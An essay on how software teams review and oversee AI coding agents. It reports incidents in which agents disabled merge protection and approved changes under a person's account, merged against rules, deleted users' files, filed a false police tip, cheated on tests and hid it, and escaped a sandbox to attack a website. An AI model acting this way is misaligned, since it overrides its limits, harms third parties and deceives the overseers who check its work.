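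Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes specialised agents that read a change in the context of the whole project. For example, if the agent that added the shop's instalment payments never touched the refund code, the diff won't show that the refund code still assumes a single payment. A reviewer that opens the refund code can notice this, but a person skimming the diff probably won't.

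The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. The tool found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 problems per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. That is more than ten problems per 1,000 lines in the small changes and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. The tool may check large changes less thoroughly, or large changes may contain more simple code.

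Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The real share of false alarms could be higher, because an engineer who disagrees with a finding can ignore it instead of marking it.

Anthropic also examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, so a third is a substantial improvement. The finding doesn't show how many false alarms the review would have raised, or whether engineers would have acted on its warnings. It is also mainly evidence that Claude can check people's work, because Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed, whereas the tool now mostly reads code that Claude wrote.

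### Whether a model can check its own kind

Suppose five reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given bug about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they all have the same blind spots, together they will still miss 30%, just as one reviewer does. Five copies of a model fall somewhere in between.

Copies of a model tend to fail together. When METR gave an agent the same task several times, the attempts usually all succeeded or all failed. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports the same pattern from replaying real code changes with several models. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, whatever the effort setting.

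A model can still find some of its own mistakes, because reviewing is a different task from writing. In the study by Patel and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 avoided more hidden defects when it reviewed its finished work, though it also broke some correct code. Starting the reviewer in a new conversation probably also helps, because the reviewer doesn't inherit the author's misreading of the request, but a new conversation won't add knowledge the model lacks.

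For this reason, paddo has a model from another company review each change after Claude does. Five weeks of logs include 51 second reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude checked and agreed was real, and in 29 it found a serious one. In one case, a program counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and two other models independently found the error. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

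The figures are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of those bugs entered the code after Claude's review. The logs also don't include a second review by Claude, which would be the most useful comparison. Any second reviewer will find something the first one missed, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model. But one more review costs little compared with a double refund, so a team can reasonably try it without waiting for better data.

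### Review by risk on the Claude Code team

The team that builds Claude Code bases the amount of human review on what a change could break. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu says that Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, produces 65% of the pull requests that the product engineers merge. A code owner must still read every change to the core of Claude Code, such as the standing instructions it gives its model. Claude reviews many changes to the outer layers of the product without a human reviewer.

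The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer had caught every known problem in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review of those files. If a change later causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of test cases, and a new version of the reviewer must do at least as well on that set as the previous version.

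This method teaches the reviewer only about failures that somebody notices. Once people stop reading a file, the team no longer learns what a person would have found there. A bug that crashes the program will cause an incident and become a test case, but a design flaw, such as storing the clinic's opening hours in fifteen places, may not cause any trouble for years. The team could check for such flaws by having engineers read a random sample of the changes that needed no human approval.

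*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the team's process as of October. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a new conversation. The project's automatic checks, bug-hunting agents and a separate security review follow, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then rates the change's risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. According to paddo, changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program's automatic updater, always need a person's approval. Employees use a new feature before customers do, and the team can switch it off quickly.

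The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person may be the author. In March, Anthropic still described approving a pull request as a decision for people.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted (undid after merging) fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that less human reading of the code didn't lead to a sharp rise in obvious failures. But if a team used to revert 50 of 1,000 merged changes, doubling the number of changes and cutting the revert rate by 40% would mean 60 reverts, so users may have encountered as many bad changes as before. Reverts also exclude bugs that nobody has found yet or that the team fixed with a later change.

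Automated review can also go on for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A large program always has more old problems, and each repair gives the reviewer new code to examine. According to paddo, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

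Anthropic's published advice is somewhat more cautious than this team's practice. *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval alongside the automated review. *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that people with the relevant expertise should review legal risks, security-sensitive code and the points where a system receives untrusted data.

### What reviewers no longer learn

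Code review also teaches people how a program works, because they read one another's changes. Wang et al. call this the second job of review, after finding bugs. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the tool's code or needs to.

The claim is reasonable if the emphasis is on "complete". Hardly anyone has ever understood all of a large program, and teams managed because somebody understood each part. A developer can now ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar part. The core of Claude Code still has owners who read every change.

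The outer layers are more doubtful, since Claude may have both written and reviewed them. If it misunderstood why a piece of code exists, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake. Some knowledge isn't in the code. In the online shop, only one developer remembers that storing copies of the order page once showed customers each other's addresses. If that developer no longer reviews changes to the page, nobody will stop an agent from storing copies again.

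*The Greenfield Privilege* objects that calls to end code review come from new projects where nobody is teaching anybody and from companies that sell a replacement. Its author reviews code for a team in neither group. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, also thinks the right approach to review depends on the project, because a side project with a dozen users has almost nothing in common with a ten-year-old business system.

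People at Anthropic notice the loss of understanding too. One employee, whom the company quoted anonymously, said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Teams that merge without human review

Some teams let agents merge most or all of their changes with no person reading them first. On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, Codex both writes and merges the code. According to *The Greenfield Privilege*, people look at the code only after it is merged, if at all.

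CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. It relies on a record of the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review need human review of their work until their record improves. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, would still send changes to payments, access rights and database structure to an engineer who owns that area. The system works only if a company can trace defects to the person responsible, and just 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users.

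*My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes how an individual developer has code checked without reading it. Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, and has agents run the checks that use the fewest resources first. A model from a different family then reviews the change and must give evidence for each problem it reports. Bronsdon questions another model about the exceptions and makes the decisions that need judgement. Bronsdon would still have humans read the code of critical systems, such as those where a failure could kill people.

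All of these teams depend heavily on tests. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds:

| Kind of test | What it does | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Uses the whole program as a customer would | Buy a lamp in three instalments and return it |
| Property | Checks that a rule holds for many different inputs | Instalments always add up to the price |
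| Differential | Compares two versions on the same inputs | The old and new order pages show the same orders |

The property test would have caught the missing cent in the earlier instalment example, whatever the price of the order. But somebody has to think of the rule it tests first, preferably not the agent that wrote the feature.

None of the three has published a comparison of defects with and without human review. The Claude Code team's revert figures come closest, but that team still has people approve its riskiest changes.

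### The approvals at Bashi AI

A rule that requires a person's approval works only if the system can verify that a person gave it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how it protects customers' data, and planned to show the auditors that someone other than the author had approved each change.

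Manji leads a team with two other engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all through Manji's own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved them. GitHub recorded the approvals as Manji's.

From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any change to the main code unless it had a passing test run and an approval from a second account. In the next two weeks, 263 changes entered the main code, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them met the rule. An engineer's account approved 192 of them. For the other 71 (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the pull request also had markers showing that an agent had worked on the code, but an auditor would have seen one person checking another's work.

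Manji decided some of those 71 changes personally and had a session relay the decision, but left others to the sessions. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so it's no longer possible to tell. The other 192 approvals may not all reflect a close human reading either. One engineer said that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided.

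Agents also merged changes that the rule would have blocked. In late September, before the company enforced the rule consistently, agents repeatedly switched it off, merged code and switched it back on. In one case a script did this in ten seconds. Most of these merges took place under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded, but the account subject to the rule could also suspend it. On 1 October a merge script read the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed their tests, when three had failed and no test run for the fourth had started before the merge.

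In the fastest case, on 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. They belonged to a chain of eight, each based on the one before, in which agents had redesigned the user interface. An engineer had approved all eight, but each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so for six of the seven the approval applied to an older version. Tests of the new versions began only 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. GitHub allowed this because the rule protected only the main code and the version customers were using.

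The rule did work at the last step. GitHub cancelled the old approval of the combined change, and the engineer had to approve it again before it could enter the main code. The new approval came 34 minutes after the seven merges, which left at most about 1.5 seconds for each of the 1,325 changed lines. That may have been enough time, because the engineer had already reviewed the eight parts, but GitHub's records can't show how carefully anyone read the combined change.

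Both engineers told Manji that their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automatic checks. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first correct a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the correction.

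Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, naming only people as code owners, and requiring a code owner's approval. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because an agent allowed to open pull requests on GitHub is also allowed to approve them. Since September, GitHub's own reviewing agent has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number.

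Bashi AI hadn't yet tried these remedies when Manji wrote the paper. The evidence also comes from a single small company, and Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the questions, and used Claude to help write the results. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

### Turning a rule into a permission

In August, one of Bashi AI's agents merged two pull requests although its instructions were to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them were only text that an agent might not follow.

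*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes Whelk, a software project with one human developer and many agents. The agents had a written rule never to merge changes, but on 24 September one of them did. Four days later Duncan Grazier changed the server's permissions so that it refuses any agent's request to merge, and no agent had merged anything since then when the essay appeared in November. Another rule, against adding comments to the code, was still only written in a file, and the agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks.

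One broken rule on one project is little evidence of how often agents disobey. But a server can refuse a request whether or not the agent follows the rules, unless the agent can change the server's permissions, as Bashi AI's agents could.

Reviewer agents read every change to Whelk, but they can only advise, and Grazier makes each decision. Grazier also forbids the agents to suggest ways of checking less, such as reading only a sample or letting low-risk changes through on tests alone. The Claude Code team in effect lets low-risk changes through on tests alone in its outer layers. Grazier accepts being the bottleneck because people will trust Whelk with private data. Grazier also keeps each change under 1,500 hand-written lines. At 18 seconds per line, a change of that size would take seven and a half hours to read. If a careful reviewer could read ten ordinary changes a day, Anthropic would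 have needed 3,000 such reviewers to read what it merged each day in September.

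## What goes wrong when nobody is checking

Suppose the online shop lets an agent work all night with nobody approving its commands, and merges the result in the morning without reading it. The agent might wipe the order database while deleting old test files. It might finish its task and then rewrite the invoice code without being asked. It might get a failing refund test to pass by writing code that always returns the number the test expects. Or it might do what the developer asked but add a fifth copy of the pricing code, making the program a little harder to change.

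An unsupervised agent can make an honest mistake with large effects, go beyond its task, cheat, or slowly damage the code. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss the others. A backup would save the order database but wouldn't expose the fake refund code. A reviewer who spots that code in the morning would be hours too late to prevent the damage to the database.

It is hard to say how common each failure is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, researchers' usual term for cheating. Nobody has verified the reports, and they only cover what users noticed. Developers can easily spot a missing folder, but they can't report cheating that fooled them. None of the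 site's main categories covers slow damage.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and about a week later several users said it had deleted their data. It-daily's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* reports that the technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three other developers, some of whom lost live data as well as local files.

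OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting users' files, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who announced the findings (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer and was running it without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change HOME, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder.

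The short statement doesn't give the exact sequence, but the mistake could arise like this. An agent wants to test the export button without disturbing the developer's own settings, so it sets HOME to an empty temporary folder and runs the program. Afterwards it cleans up by deleting whatever folder HOME refers to. If the change to HOME applied only to an earlier command, HOME now refers to the folder with the developer's documents and projects again, and the clean-up deletes them.

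A sandbox that let the agent change files only inside the project's folder would have limited the harm. Automatic review might also have stopped the command, but only if the checker had recognised the danger. Merge review would not have helped, because the deletions would not have appeared in the diff.

OpenAI's explanation may not cover every report. Companies rarely keep a live database in somebody's personal folder, and one of the developers in Ticong's article said the damage began only after the agent had completed the task. Sottiaux described only the most common cause, so agents may have gone beyond the task in some of the other cases.

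OpenAI says such deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). It-daily adds that the company was preparing security updates. The risky settings may not be rare, since Claude Code users often bypass permissions. OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), but a warning doesn't help users who have already turned the protections off.

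### Claude's actions on real websites

Agents can go beyond their task and do things that nobody asked for or that somebody tried to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists several cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

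In the best-known case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the harm was prevented by a spam filter rather than by Anthropic's own checks.

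Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that in a web test, Claude was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so persistence doesn't explain the false tip well. Few people would think to add "don't lie to the police" to the instructions for a web test, and anyone who did would still have left out something else. It is safer to give the agent copies of websites, so that nothing it submits reaches anyone.

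Practice copies of real websites can also fail. In *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, Cross (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load. Anthropic doesn't name the agencies involved. Without a connection to the real site, the agents could only have reported that the practice one was broken.

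The police first heard about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called it "unacceptable". One likely reason is that nothing appeared to go wrong. Claude's task was to do things on web pages, and a submitted form looks like a completed task unless somebody reads it.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains the models. The shop's agent may need some internet access, but the shop can limit that access to the sites the job requires. The shop's work is more ordinary than any of Anthropic's published examples, but the risk is similar. An agent that tests the checkout on the live site could order a real lamp from a supplier.

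### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures cheating as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. The table gives some results from early December 2026, including several from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
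|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A developer would probably describe that as going beyond the task rather than fooling a test, so Gray Swan's cheating rates combine two of the failures in this section.

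The order of the best few models is uncertain, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But errors of that size can't explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%, so a team that merges unread code has good reason to consider these figures when choosing a model. The figures probably don't predict how often an agent will cheat on the team's own work, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating.

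A team can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. Reading the record of a run works better but still misses cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search such records and had people confirm what it found, but warns that the tool may have missed some cheating.

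In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect whether the agent used one. A team could do the same on a small scale by leaving the expected answers to a made-up task in a file the agent has no reason to open, then checking whether the agent opens it. This only measures how the agent responds to shortcuts the team has thought of.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect persisted on a new problem with no shared work, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted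 cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A rejected pull request usually stays on GitHub, where other agents can read it. If Vaid's result holds outside the experiments, a team that catches an agent cheating should also keep other agents from seeing how it was done.

In the worst known case, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test in July broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Willison (2026), citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the attack lasted five days. A sandbox that would stop a mistaken clean-up command may not contain a strong model that is trying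 to escape.

### Damage that no single change reveals

A fifth copy of the price code, like the clinic's scattered opening hours, causes trouble only when something has to change. SlopCodeBench found this kind of decay in most runs, and a reviewer who sees one change at a time is unlikely to notice it.

A team keeps up its understanding of a program by changing code as well as reviewing it. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, points out that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions. Much of that time was wasted, but it also showed the two of them whether they still agreed about how the system worked. An agent can make the change without the two of them talking. The problem may not show up in the team's records. At Bashi AI, for example, agents had given some of the approvals that appeared under a person's name.

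Checking for slow damage means looking at the whole program from time to time. A team could track how much of its code is duplicated, or ask a developer every few months to explain one part of the system without an agent's help. If nobody can explain how refunds work, for example, the team has found a problem that its merge reviews missed.

### How soon people notice and what they can undo

The table compares the four failures, using the cases above and what seems likely where there are no measurements.

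| Failure | When people notice | Whether they can undo it | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake with large effects | Often at once | Only with a backup | A sandbox |
| Going beyond the task | Sometimes after months | Often not, if it affects outsiders | Limits on what the agent can reach |
| Cheating | When someone tests or uses the result | The code yes, its effects not always | Tests the agent can't see or change |
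| Slow damage | After months or years | Yes, but at growing cost | Regular review of the whole program |

Noticing a failure early helps only if something can still be done about it. Shumer quickly knew that the files were gone, but he couldn't recover them without a backup. With cheating, much of the harm comes from finding it late. If a reviewer finds the fake refund code before the merge, the team only has to delete a few lines, but if a customer finds it a month later, the shop also has to work out which customers it paid the wrong amount.

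In its study of API use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but the chance of at least one grows with the length of a run. If such actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including one or more (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are surely concentrated in certain jobs, since an agent that emails customers can't take back any of its messages and one that edits code in a sandbox may never do anything permanent. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, such as sending an email the user wanted sent.

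Counting single actions works badly for some of the failures in the table. Deleting a folder is reversible if a copy exists, but the command alone doesn't show whether one does. Each step of slow damage is easy to undo on the day it happens, but once hundreds of later changes have built on it, removing it may mean rewriting all of them. In Reward Hacking in the Wild, 3.4% of user reports described irreversible or critical harm and 79% described minor harm or none. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of all actions rather than of reported incidents.

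### What companies choose to disclose

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at those organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without that information nobody else can check whether the impact was minimal.

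Companies also decide when to disclose what their agents have done. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Cross reports that after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's AI task force told companies to report unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called the requirement "not optional".

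Even if incidents were reported promptly, the reports wouldn't be enough to compare companies. To turn OpenAI's "extremely rarely" into a rate, readers would need to know how many times people ran the model with full access. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't look, and so may appear less safe. Gray Swan's tests avoid this problem by giving every model the same scenarios. The company says it pays for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tests cover only 25 scenarios that Gray Swan designed, however, and nobody outside the AI companies can count what agents do in the millions of runs that no one reads.

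## Why teams must keep revising what they trust agents to do

A team that can't read every change its agents make has to choose which ones to read. One way is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > r

where p is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d is the share of those faults that review catches, L is the loss if one gets through, and r is the cost of the review. The table applies this rule to the online shop. All the numbers are illustrative.

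| Task | p | d | L | Loss prevented (p × d × L) | Cost of review (r) | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 0.05 | 0.6 | $500 | $15 | $30 | No |
| Feature | 0.15 | 0.5 | $4,000 | $300 | $120 | Yes |
| Feature, with a better model | 0.03 | 0.5 | $4,000 | $60 | $120 | No |
| System design | 0.10 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

At first the shop should merge bug fixes without reading them, but review features such as payment by instalments. Then a better model cuts the chance of a serious fault in a feature from 15% to 3%, and reviewing features is no longer worthwhile. The developers now have spare time and a more capable agent, so they ask it to redesign the order system. A serious fault there would cost $100,000, so they need to review the redesign.

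Review breaks even when p equals r / (d × L), which is 10% for bug fixes, 6% for features and 4% for designs. The shop only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even value for each type of task.

The rule uses averages, which is reasonable for a loss of $500 but not for one that would close the business. It also leaves out what people learn about a program by reading changes to it, so the formula somewhat understates the value of review.

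Automated review makes the human review that follows it less valuable. Suppose an agent checks each feature first and removes half of the serious faults, so that p falls from 0.15 to 0.075. If people still catch 50% of the remaining faults, a $120 human review prevents $150 of loss. But those faults are probably harder to see. If people catch only 35% of them, the review prevents $105 of loss and costs more than it saves.

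The same rule applies to step approval. Suppose one command in 100,000 would do $50,000 of damage, and answering an approval prompt takes ten seconds, or about 20 cents of a developer's time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate each answer prevents about 7 cents of damage. A developer who caught every dangerous command would prevent 50 cents of damage per answer, so these prompts are worth having only if people read them.

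### How much a clean record proves

p is usually the hardest of the four numbers to know. Teams tend to estimate it from the agent's record, but a record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

If an agent fails each task independently with probability q, the chance that it completes n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the run even less likely. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

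So 300 clean bug fixes support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. Ten clean fixes support an upper limit of only 26%, and a single failure among the 300 would raise their limit to about 1.6%. The next table, which also uses illustrative numbers, shows how long the shop would need to build a good enough record to drop each kind of review.

| Task | Review stops paying below | Clean tasks needed | Tasks the shop does | Time needed |
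|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 10% | 30 | 15 a week | 2 weeks |
| Feature | 6% | 50 | 2 a week | 6 months |
| System design | 4% | 75 | 2 a year | 37 years |

The shop can learn within weeks whether to trust an agent with bug fixes. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the shop will probably have changed models before it has seen one model build 50 features, and it will never see one produce 75 designs.

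Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that failures are independent, which they weren't when METR repeated tasks. If the shop's 300 fixes were of only ten kinds, and the agent either always or never got a given kind right, the 300 fixes would be no more informative than ten, and the bound would be 26% again. Anthropic's 800 fixes all dealt with one class of errors, so they are good evidence about that class but weak evidence about other bugs.

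The calculation also assumes that the team notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious faults, 300 clean reviews support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the fault rate, not 1%. Some faults take weeks to appear, as the one in pytest did, so the shop shouldn't count last week's merges yet. Once a team stops reviewing, it notices fewer faults, so the agent's record looks better.

### When the count starts again

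The bound holds for one model, in one harness, on one kind of task. Changing any of these can greatly change the failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on command-line tasks varied widely between harnesses, and two models that did about equally well on bug fixes scored very differently on LoLBench's design proposals.

Restarting the track record from zero for every new model may be too strict. AI companies generally improve their models, so the old model's record is some evidence about its successor. But a new version can be better at finishing tasks and still be less suitable for unsupervised work.

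OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but dropped it in late September after alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

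A team that counted only completed tasks would have seen an improvement and might have given GPT-6.1 Astra more freedom. The dishonesty would also have made its work harder to review. Suppose the shop's agent can't test refunds because the payment service has locked its test account. If it claims that everything passed instead of reporting the problem, the reviewer will probably check other things rather than test the refunds by hand. So a new model can change d as well as p.

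New versions also bring improvements. GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the next model as much harder to manipulate into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, adds that the new model did better at avoiding destructive actions, but expresses doubt that tests on simulated everyday tasks can show whether a model is aligned. A team that had banned OpenAI's models from its servers after the deletions would still have had good reason to test them again in September.

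GPT-6.2 Astra, the version that OpenAI did release, was better than GPT-6 Astra in one way and worse in another. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that it behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The shop might therefore trust its code more than GPT-6 Astra's but trust its summaries less.

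AI developers' tests stop some bad model versions before customers see them. OpenAI says Astra and similar models must now pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. But these tests can't cover every customer's situation, such as how a particular shop handles refunds on half-paid orders.

A team can test a new version on its own old tasks, whose faults it already knows. Running fifty old features might take a few days, while collecting fifty new ones would take the shop six months. But the results may be too favourable if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

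It also makes sense to review more of the real work for a while after changing models. Suppose the shop reads one feature in ten, and a new version raises the chance of a serious fault back to 15%. If reviewers catch half the faults in what they read, they will find the first one, on average, after the agent has built about 133 features. If they read every feature, they will find it after about 13.

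### How the Claude Code team changed its rules

In June 2026 Anthropic published an account of how the Claude Code team had changed the way it works, based on a talk by director of engineering Fiona Fung. After Fung joined, the team wrote a six-month roadmap, but so much changed with Claude Code that the roadmap was out of date by the third month. The team has since rewritten several of its norms.

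| | Old norm | New norm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan the product six months ahead | Build a prototype, let colleagues use it and act on their comments |
| Questions about code | Find the person who wrote it | Ask Claude, then consider automating the question |
| Code review | People review everything | Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review where their expertise matters |
| Roles | Engineers write code, product managers plan, designers design | Product managers also build prototypes, and engineers do some design |

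Fung expects the right balance of trust and checking to keep changing as models improve, so a job that needs a person today may not need one with the next model. The team's later practice fits this expectation, since by October it let some changes merge without human approval.

The roadmap is evidence about planning, not trust, but a rule about what agents may do also rests on a guess, in this case about what they will get wrong. If a product plan lasts three months, that guess may not last much longer. Other teams may not need to revise their rules as often. The Claude Code team builds the tool it uses, works at the company that trains the model, and can change its own processes easily. A bank's programmers may have to follow rules that outside auditors check.

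Fung recommends three measures for teams that change their processes: how quickly new colleagues become productive, how long pull requests take, and what share of changes Claude helped to make. None of these counts faults, so a team could improve all three by merging every change unread. Fung does warn against mistaking the amount of work for success, and says the real measure is whether a team is solving its problem. To decide what to trust agents with, a team would also need to know how many serious faults it finds per hundred changes, for each model and kind of task.

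### How teams come to trust agents too much

Teams can come to trust an agent more without any new evidence that it deserves it. People tire of approval requests and check them less carefully, and as the amount of code grows, reviewers have less time for each line. People also lose track of how a program works when they neither write nor read its code, so they notice fewer of its faults.

The review rule can make this worse, because all of these pressures lower d, the share of faults that reviewers catch. Suppose the shop's reviewers become so hurried that they catch 15% of the serious faults in features instead of 50%. With the original model, review then prevents $90 of loss (0.15 × 0.15 × $4,000) at a cost of $120, so under the rule the shop should stop reviewing features, even though the agent hasn't improved. Before a team drops a review that costs more than it saves, it should find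 out which number changed. If d has fallen, the team might do better to ask for smaller pull requests or give reviewers more time.

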